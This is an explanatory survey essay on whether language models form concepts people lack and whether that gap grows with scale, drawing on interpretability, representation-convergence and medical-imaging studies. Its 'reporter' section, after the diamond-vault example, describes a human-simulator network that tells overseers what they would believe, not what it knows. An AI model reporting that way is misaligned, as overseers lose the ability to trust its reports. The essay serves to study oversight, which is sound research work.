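# Human-native and machine-native concepts in language models, and whether the gap between them grows with scale

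## What makes a concept easy for people or easy for machines

Large language models learn from human writing, but the concepts they rely on can differ from those a person would take from the same text. Some concepts are easy for people and hard for models, while others are the reverse, and a model may rely on a regularity that no reader has noticed. This difference matters most to anyone who has to check a model's work, because checking a line of reasoning requires following the concepts in it. The evidence is mixed on whether the difference grows as models get larger or more capable.

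A human-native concept is one that people learn and use easily but a given model learns or uses with difficulty, if at all. A machine-native concept is the reverse, easy for the model and difficult or impossible for people. Both terms are descriptive labels and neither is settled in the research literature. The nearest established expressions are H−M and M−H, which come from a diagram of two overlapping sets, and "alien concepts", which covers a narrower and more worrying case.

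### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in two main stages. The first, pre-training, uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. Developers feed the network a vast body of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or word fragment. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are the strengths of the connections. The network acquires any rules it has for handling language through these adjustments, without anyone writing them down.

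Post-training then prepares the model for use. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual methods as further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Pre-training pushes a model towards the way people write, but a reward for correct answers does not, because the model earns it however it reaches the right answer.

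Many recent models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The survey's example is a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube". A model with a chain of thought first wrote out the cases for a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then answered "coffee bean".

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. A pattern in these numbers that stands for an input or an idea is a representation, and a direction or unit that responds to one recognisable property, such as text being in French, is a feature. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern stands for a property. First, the pattern has to correlate with the property.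 Second, the model has to use the pattern, so that performance falls when a researcher removes the information. Third, a researcher should be able to insert the pattern while the model processes another input and make the model treat that input as if it had the property. The last two conditions are needed because, with correlation alone, researchers could find human concepts in a model that never uses them.

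### The sets M and H

The most useful definition of a concept for comparing people with machines comes from work on chess. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. In the paper's example, someone who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds. The paper tests for a concept by transfer, checking whether a second learner who receives it does better at the task.

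A concept differs from a fact in that it can be used again to classify new cases. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the haiku, whose rules can be used to classify any number of poems, with the year of Abraham Lincoln's birth, which has no such use. A model may therefore hold millions more facts than any person without having any concept that people lack.

The standard picture of the difference comes from Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. Later papers trace it to her 2022 keynote *Beyond interpretability*. She drew two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts a machine has. The overlap, M∩H, holds the concepts that both can use to communicate. H−M holds the concepts only people have, and M−H those only the machine has. In the usual example of M−H, the Go program AlphaGo astonished expert commentators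 with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Concepts may be easier for people when they involve objects. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares 2,456 rules that people wrote for abstract reasoning problems with 914 written by three AI models. People were substantially more likely to use words related to objects, but the models used such words too. Across 16 groups of concepts, people used 13 more often than the models did, sometimes only slightly more. These differences of degree are a good reason to describe concepts as more or less native to a learner instead of present or absent.

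Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that most concepts that people and machines appear to share would turn out to differ on inspection. They cite a single unit in an OpenAI network that researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would prefer to write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from the human one in systematic ways. However, they assume this difference between people and machines and do not try to prove it.

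### Three ways to measure ease

One way to measure how easy a concept is to learn is to count the examples a learner needs. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) show how much that count depends on the learner. They trained small models on the text of chess games but didn't correct the models' predictions at positions where the player to move was in check. The models still read the moves played there. Marosi and Antal later turned the corrections on and measured how much data the models needed to learn to escape check. For comparison, they also taught the models a scrambled version of the rule, in which a fixed permutation relabelled every move.

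New models needed the same amount of data to learn the real rule and the scrambled one, to within a factor of 1.06. Models that had already learned the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. They learned the real rule with less than 1 per cent of the data a new model needs, or 3.1 to 7.5 per cent counting a short warm-up that contained none of the withheld lessons. The difficulty of a rule therefore depends on what the learner already knows, and two rules that are equally hard for a beginner can differ greatly in difficulty for an experienced learner.

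The same experiment suggests comparing a person with a model by the order in which concepts rank for each, from fewest examples needed to most. If people need more examples for concept A than for concept B, and a model needs more for B than for A, then A is the more machine-native of the two. Raw counts are of little use for this comparison because a model reads more text in training than anyone could in a lifetime.

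Another way to measure a concept's difficulty is by the length of the shortest description that lets a learner pick it out, in words the learner already knows. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of explaining "horse" to a culture that has never seen one. Most readers need only the one word, but that culture needs a description of the horse's anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the more general claim that the best explanation of anything inside a model depends on the concepts the interpreter starts with.

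A third measure of ease is how much work it takes to apply a concept once it has been learned. A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and a schoolchild can learn this from a sentence and a few examples. Deciding whether a particular twelve-digit number is prime takes a person with a pencil many hours and an ordinary computer program almost no time. Primes are therefore easy for people by the first two measures but hard by this one. For a language model that reasons in writing, a natural measure of work is the length of its chain of thought. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that larger models solved harder arithmetic and algorithmic problems than smaller ones, but their correct solutions were not systematically shorter. Being able to apply a concept is different from being able to apply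 it with little work, so a gap between people and machines could widen on one measure while it narrows on another.

### Known, teachable and untranslatable

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that people may come to understand some of the concepts in M−H with effort, a good translation or a good explanation. They call the rest alien concepts, which in practice cannot be translated into human terms. A machine concept may therefore be already known to people, teachable to them, or untranslatable in practice.

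Whether a concept can be taught depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues had four top grandmasters study the play of the chess program AlphaZero, and the grandmasters got better at finding the moves it preferred. The researchers chose such strong players partly because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best just beyond what they can do unaided. The same lesson might be far too hard for a club player. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to adapt to the learner through conversation, keeping track of what the user already understands and adjusting each explanation to fit.

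Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe the AlphaZero concepts as alien but learnable, which is a contradiction under the stricter definition of "alien". The strict sense is also much harder to establish. One successful lesson is enough to show that a concept is teachable, but a failed explanation may only have been a bad one, so showing that a concept is alien means ruling out every explanation anyone might yet think of. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore only conjecture that models contain few or no alien concepts that matter to their behaviour, and they offer no argument that this is true.

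Even if a concept can be translated into ordinary words, an explanation that relies on it may be too long to use, however clear each sentence is. Suppose an explanation uses a concept 50 times. If the concept has a one-word name, those uses take 50 words. If it needs a 30-word paraphrase instead, they take 1,500, and the reader has to recognise the same idea in the paraphrase every time. If three of those 30 words themselves stand for unnamed concepts that need 30 words each, one use takes 117 words (27 plain words and three paraphrases), and 50 uses take 5,850.

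Coining a word for a concept avoids repeating a long description, but this helps only if the reader learns the concept and not merely the label. Defining the word once in 30 words and then using it 50 times takes 80 words in all. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue for coining words, and ask their readers to imagine having to describe a house each time they wanted to mention one. Short names also let people build new ideas out of old ones, as "houseboat" and "courthouse" build on "house." However, a reader who meets dozens of new words at once has to learn them all before following the explanation.

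### Foreign concepts, foreign wording and unwritten reasoning

People may struggle to follow a model's output because the concept is foreign to them, because a familiar concept is in unfamiliar wording, or because the model did the reasoning without writing it down. They tend to assume the first explanation, but often the cause is one of the other two.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear case of foreign wording. The researchers added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a small Google model, and trained only the numbers that encode that word, until asking for an answer of that kind produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, one it gave was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word cut the median reply of a different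 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because no English speaker would take it to mean "brief". Brevity is a familiar concept, so a one-line dictionary entry is enough to explain the word to people.

Whole sentences can be unfamiliar to people in the same way. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) finds that many leading models use constructions that are grammatical in English but rare in human writing, and that these constructions are associated with difficulty in comprehension.

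A model can express a foreign concept in ordinary words. If it calls a piece of code "good" but its standard differs from the reader's, the reader will misunderstand even though every word is familiar. This is arguably worse than odd wording for someone overseeing the model, because odd wording is at least noticeable.

Unwritten reasoning is computation that stays in the network's internal numbers. It can be as simple as adding two figures and printing only the total. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a post on what models can do without a chain of thought, suggests that reasoning could drift further from human patterns of thought if human text no longer constrains it. That would connect unwritten reasoning to foreign concepts, but the connection is a hypothesis about training and does not follow merely from the reasoning being unwritten.

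*Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a proposed taxonomy, grew out of conversations in which some AI safety researchers used "neuralese" for long chains of internal computation while others used it for a strange language in the visible text. The taxonomy reserves "neuralese" for the internal kind and calls the visible kind "linguistic drift". The distinction matters because a garbled chain of thought is direct evidence only of foreign wording. Treating it as evidence of a foreign concept requires further work, such as translating the passage and checking whether anything unfamiliar remains.

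### Scale and capability

A language model's scale is its number of parameters, the amount of its training data and the computation used in training. Its capability is how well it performs. For years developers raised capability mostly by raising scale, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

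Small models have also caught up with older, larger ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates from data on more than 5,000 open models that the model size needed to reach one fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. However, it notes that some developers are suspected of tuning their models to the tests.

The catching-up is greater in skills than in stored facts, a difference that bears on concepts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, separates procedural skill, such as reasoning or following instructions, from factual knowledge. Better training packs more skill into the same number of parameters. But a model cannot infer an obscure founding year from anything else it has learned, and storing that year takes about nine bits however good the training is. If recall had improved at the pace of general capability, accuracy on Li's obscure questions would have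 risen by 0.0129 a month across 100 open models. The measured trend was 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds the same split, estimating that the best recent models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 94 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems but only about 52 per cent on a test that draws on broad knowledge.

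The gap between M and H could grow with capability without growing with scale, or the reverse. Reinforcement learning, for example, could change how a model writes and which concepts it relies on without adding parameters. Comparing a small model from 2023 with a large one from 2026 cannot separate the effects of scale from those of other improvements, because size, data and post-training all changed together. Isolating scale requires models of several sizes built to the same recipe, and isolating post-training requires one model before and after it.

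## Theoretical arguments that the gap should close or widen

Some researchers expect the gap between people's concepts and models' concepts to close by itself, because they think the world or the training data pushes every capable learner towards the same concepts. Others expect it to widen once models outperform people. Each argument rests on at least one premise that could be false.

### Natural abstraction

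The argument for closing that relies least on facts about neural networks is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He splits it into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
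3. Many kinds of learner, including artificial ones, arrive at roughly the same summaries.

If all three are true, a capable model will learn roughly the concepts people have, at least about the physical world.

Wentworth illustrates the first claim with balls bouncing in a box. Small uncertainties about their positions grow with every collision, until nobody can predict where any one ball will be. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so a useful summary contains those three numbers and little else. Similarly, someone predicting how a gearbox behaves needs only the angle of each gear and can ignore the atoms.

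The second claim is more doubtful for some concepts than for others. The concept "tree" depends mostly on trees, so any learner that has to deal with trees has a reason to form it. "Justice" also depends on human instincts and history, which a different kind of learner need not share. On the third claim, Wentworth hoped to prove theorems about which learners form which abstractions, but he wrote that researchers still lacked the tools even to test the hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of his research programme, separates the claim that many learners form similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what those abstractions are, so the claim could be true even if the mathematics is wrong.

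The hypothesis also allows for machine-native concepts. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, though zero is as natural a concept as any. A model could likewise form a natural concept before people do, and people would then have to learn it from the model.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concept is certain to translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob observe two things, X₁ and X₂, and agree exactly on the probability of every outcome. Each of them explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden variable. Alice's variable, Λ, has to account for the whole connection, so that once she knows Λ, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂:

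P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Bob's variable must do the same but can otherwise be anything. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if she could work hers out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium passes this test, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either of two distant parts. Once Alice knows the temperature, she learns nothing more about one part from the details of the other.

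The requirement is necessary because Bob might use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for the connection. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂. The requirement is also sufficient, because anything that can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is part of what connects them, and Bob's variable accounts for all of that. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

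The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, which is its weak point when applied to people and models. The assumption fails when a model predicts better than people, and that is the case in which a widening gap would matter most. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Finding it could still take more computation than is available.

### Recovering concepts from text

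A second argument for closing starts from the way language models learn. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts generate text: a combination of concept values, c, determines how likely any context x and any next word y are. They prove that a model which predicts the next word well enough will represent the context approximately as

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

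The square brackets contain a list of the log probabilities of each possible combination of concept values, given the text so far. With two concepts, language (English or French) and tone (positive or negative), the list has four entries. A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector, so the model's representation is a linear transformation of the list plus a constant.

The proof equates two expressions for the probability of the next word. A language model scores each possible next word by multiplying f(x) by a vector for that word, then rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The assumed process gives the probability of the same word as a sum over combinations of concepts. For a perfect predictor, the two are equal. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one word from the equation for another cancels the rescaling term. With enough of these differences, one can solve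 for f(x).

This requires plenty of data, a flexible enough network and successful training, and scale should help with all three. The other conditions concern the language. The context and the next word together must almost determine which concepts are present, and the proof needs a varied set of reference words that each change the concepts' probabilities only slightly.

Liu and colleagues call the hidden variables "human-interpretable concepts", but the proof doesn't assume that people can interpret them. The theorem also applies to any regularity that shapes what people write, even if no reader has noticed it. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect H−M to shrink for concepts that leave traces in text, but not a reason to expect M−H to shrink.

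The linear transformation A can also lose information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a model's representation may consist of a few thousand numbers, so A has to discard most of the list. A can still preserve single concepts, and Liu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why researchers so often find one, such as a text being in French, along a single direction. Finally, the theorem covers only next-word prediction, so it may not hold after reinforcement learning.

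### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive. The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen with size.

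For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then found the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to that image's caption, and counted how many belonged to the ten images. Three matches out of ten give a score of 0.3, and chance gives about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

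They also acknowledge that their mathematical argument strictly holds only if each kind of data captures the world completely, so that images and text correspond one to one. Real images and text don't, because a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture.

Three groups have since retested the evidence, and their results at first look contradictory. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks produce more similarity by chance, and deeper ones have more layers to compare, which raises the best score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, recomputed the scores each time, and counted only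 similarity above what shuffling produced.

After the correction, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities between items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are.

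*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even shared neighbours show only crude agreement. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. Among millions, a vision model finds a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pair of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of language models, or of vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Lengthening the captions stopped helping at about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole difference.

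Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. It had not when they judged the models by reasoning and knowledge tests. Recent models were no closer to vision models than the older trend would suggest, and the scores appeared to level off. This was also true of models without post-training. The newer models partly continued the trend when judged by how well they predicted text.

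*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the retests partly to their methods. Looking for ten neighbours among millions of items is a stricter test than looking for ten among a thousand, so some of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found reflects the finer scale. The adjustment for shuffled captions can also overcorrect when researchers apply it to the best score across all layers. For one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but at fixed layers the trend stayed positive. Shi and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether models converge on the same overall arrangement of concepts.

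They make a similar point about *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which reports convergence in the shortest network of links that connects all the items. About 88 per cent of the links that the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the result mostly repeats the neighbour score. The only convergence that remains after the retests is in coarse categories.

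A high similarity score may have little to do with what models learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks scored 0.864 on CKA, a measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Part of the similarity therefore comes from the networks' shared design, and training made them less alike by this measure. Trained models also agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

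*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that two models' representations can have similar numerical structure without standing for the same things. To show that they do stand for the same things, researchers would have to look at how each model uses its representations in a task.

### Convergence with people

Even complete convergence between models would not show that they were converging with people. If two separately trained chess programs both learn a strategic idea that no human player knows, they become more like each other and less like people. The three pressures that Huh and colleagues describe would produce this outcome whenever the best representation for a set of tasks contains something people lack.

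Extending the argument from models to people requires the premise that human brains have also arrived at the shared representation. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this premise explicitly and predicts from it that larger models, and models trained on more kinds of task, should match brain activity more closely. Huh and colleagues cite some evidence for the premise, such as the similarity between how language models arrange colours and how people perceive them. They also note that developers often try to build systems that reason as people do. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from that aim rather than from the structure of the world.

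### Automatic convergence and the reply from superhuman skill

The most direct argument that the gap should close is an extrapolation from past progress. Hewitt and colleagues describe this "automatic convergence" view but reject it. On this view, the overlap between M and H has grown quickly, as models that could barely write a coherent paragraph gave way to models that write poetry and code. Larger models trained on more data will keep improving, so the remaining gap should shrink and eventually disappear.

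Growing overlap between human and model concepts doesn't imply that M−H, the set of concepts only the model has, is shrinking, because both can grow at once. If a model goes from sharing 100 concepts with people to sharing 150, while the concepts only it has increase from 20 to 60, both sides of the debate can cite real growth. The argument works better for H−M, the set of concepts only people have, because each concept the model learns from people leaves that set.

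Hewitt and colleagues reply that people still can't explain why changing one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer drastically, and they expect such cases to persist. Their main reply is that a system better than any person at some task does things people don't know how to do. As such systems become more common and get further ahead, they will rely more on knowledge that people lack, so the gap should widen.

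The argument is weak where it infers unfamiliar concepts from superhuman performance, which can also come from speed, memory or accuracy. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person using only arithmetic that people invented. A chess program could win by examining more positions while judging each one by familiar ideas such as king safety. Supporting the argument would require cases where superhuman skill comes from an unfamiliar concept.

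Such cases seem to exist, since the grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught apparently learned something new from AlphaZero's play. But the same result shows that people can sometimes remove a concept from M−H by learning it. Whether the gap widens then depends on whether machines find new concepts faster than people can learn them, which the argument from superhuman skill doesn't establish.

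### A reporter that says what people want to hear

A mismatch in concepts could also make it hard to find out what a model knows. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) with an imaginary vault that uses cameras and automatic machinery to protect a diamond. The owners train a network, the predictor, to forecast what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. In some of these sequences, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast footage looks normal, but the predictor may have to keep track of the theft internally to predict it correctly.

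The owners therefore train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal numbers and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can supply the right answer only in cases they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on those cases:

- A direct translator finds whatever in the predictor stands for the diamond's location and answers from that.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

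The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers as long as nobody has tampered with the cameras. If the thief has left a picture, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Training can't separate the two, because the picture would also fool the people supplying the answers. Extra cameras help only until someone finds a way to defeat those too.

The owners may get whichever reporter is easier to learn. If the predictor has something close to the human concept of a diamond, direct translation is easy. If it tracks only arrangements of atoms, or uses concepts nobody has thought of, a direct translator needs a long calculation to reach "the diamond is in the vault". Simulating a person need not become harder in the same way, since the person hasn't changed. A more capable predictor could therefore make the human simulator easier to learn than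 the direct translator.

This argument shows what would follow from a mismatch but doesn't show that one will occur. Christiano, Cotra and Xu wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so a mismatch only had to be possible. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right about diamonds, even a very capable predictor will contain something close to the human concept, and a direct translator may be simple. The example also shows that oversight can fail even when the answer uses only human concepts. Everyone understands "the diamond is gone", but it is hard to get that sentence out of a system that doesn't represent the world in those terms.

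### The conjecture that few alien concepts matter

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few untranslatable concepts matter to how models behave, a view they call "explanatory optimism". The strong form says that people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and the weak form says that they can understand most of it. The conjecture assumes that people have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids to memory and thought. It applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

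They compare the idea to the result in computer science that one general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are general-purpose explainers in the same way. The comparison is suggestive, but running a procedure is different from understanding it. A person could carry out every multiplication in a small neural network by hand and learn nothing about why it gave its answer.

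One important concept that people could never understand would refute the strong form. To refute the weak form, researchers would have to show that such concepts account for most of a model's important behaviour. In either case, they would also have to show that the model uses the concept and that no explanation could make it understandable to people.

Failed attempts to teach a concept can't rule out every explanation of it, but a proof that any accurate explanation would be too long to read might do so. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours every day gets through about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. If the shortest accurate explanation of a concept were longer than that, no reader could finish it. A team could divide the work, but then nobody would understand the whole explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing case against the weak form should lead interpretability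 researchers to reconsider what they work on.

Explanatory optimism is compatible with a growing gap. M−H could double in size every year while every concept in it remained teachable.

### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the internals of neural networks, has suggested a pattern in which each camp would be right about a different range of capability. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described this pattern in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which he presented as his interpretation of Olah's views.

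Olah thought that as models become more powerful, they get harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. More powerful models have clearer concepts. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached about human level. Beyond that, he thought their concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien, making the models harder to understand.

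Hubinger reports little evidence for the curve, only Olah's experience with image networks and one named comparison. No model at the time could test the final fall. But the curve is consistent with where the other arguments apply. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies while people and models make the same predictions, and the argument from superhuman skill applies once their predictions differ. Learning from human text can give a weak model the human concepts it lacks without limiting what a stronger model adds to them.

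Hubinger doubted that the final fall was inevitable. He thought it might appear only because the curve assumes an unaided human overseer. If the overseer's abilities were extended, models might stay understandable or become more so. This would help oversight, but it would not narrow the gap between a model and an unaided person. If the extra help came from other AI systems, people would also need to be able to trust those systems' explanations.

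A language model can also reach human level in some subjects before others. It may have clear, familiar concepts of French grammar, confused concepts of a language with few written texts, and unfamiliar concepts in a branch of mathematics where reinforcement learning has taken it beyond its human examples. The average gap across all its concepts could stay flat while the gap closed in one field and widened in another.

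## Tasks that machines find easy and people hard, and the reverse

The simplest way to look for differences between people and models is to give both the same task and compare their scores. A large difference shows that one has an ability the other lacks, but it is only indirect evidence of a difference in concepts. Someone who knows what a prime number is can still fail to recognise a twelve-digit one, and a model can fail a visual puzzle because it misreads the picture.

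Success on a task can also be misleading. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The interview gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to tiny movements of the person asking the question. A score is better evidence of concepts once someone has found the cue behind it and taught that cue to another learner, which is the transfer test that Schut and colleagues used for chess.

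### Sex and race in medical images

Eye doctors can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but neural networks can. Poplin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on data from 284,335 patients. Given one photograph of a man's retina and one of a woman's, the networks could tell which was which about 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97). They also estimated age to within 3.26 years on average.

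Three years later Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, pointed out that nobody had replicated the result. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 with 84,743 photographs from a British health database. Accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on 252 photographs from an eye clinic. It was 69.4 per cent when the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, was diseased. The network therefore probably relied partly on the fovea.

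Networks trained on more photographs have generally done better. Those trained on roughly 1,700 to 3,300 images scored between 0.60 and 0.75. Untrained clinicians stay at chance, so the gap seems to grow with the amount of training data, but the studies also used different networks and patients. The network in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) scored only 0.80 with 135,667 images from a mixed clinical population, while Korot and colleagues' network scored much higher with fewer images.

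People can learn at least part of what the networks pick up, so that part is machine-native only until someone explains it. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, used a trained network to find retinal features that differ between the sexes, then taught those features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists identified sex from retinal images no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards their scores rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. But the network had an AUC of 0.73, so the result doesn't show that people could learn whatever else Poplin and colleagues' network used to reach 0.97.

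A later study by the same group shows why the rest may be hard to extract. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained networks on retinal images from diabetic patients and made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer. The maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. They didn't show which features of those regions mattered, and the researchers write that this remains unclear.

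The best-known result on race is harder to interpret. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could identify patients' recorded race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Body mass index, an obvious candidate for the cue, gave an AUC of only 0.55 by itself. The networks still performed well on images so degraded that clinical experts often couldn't do the task. According to *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, nobody had known that such scans revealed race.

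Part of the cue may come from how the X-ray was made rather than from the body. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that the way hospitals take and process X-rays affects the networks' predictions. If patients of different races tend to be X-rayed on different machines, a network can predict race partly by recognising the machine. That would still be a regularity people hadn't noticed, but it would be a fact about hospitals rather than a new concept in anatomy.

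### Image features that people overlook

Networks also use patterns that people overlook in ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They took small photographs of ten kinds of object and changed each one too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an existing network misclassify it. The network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, for example. They then labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures altered and relabelled in this way.

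To a person, this training set looks mislabelled, yet the new network classified 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing. This was possible only because the tiny changes contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. In a stricter version, the false labels followed a fixed rule. Every picture of a dog, for example, got the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would misclassify real ones. The network still classified 44 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly.

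Later work has weakened both halves of the claim that these features are useful but imperceptible. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the features were of little use to networks trained by methods other than labelling images. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of altered images and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when neither image looked like a cat. The difference between people and networks in sensitivity to these alterations is therefore partly one of degree.

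### Guessing the next word

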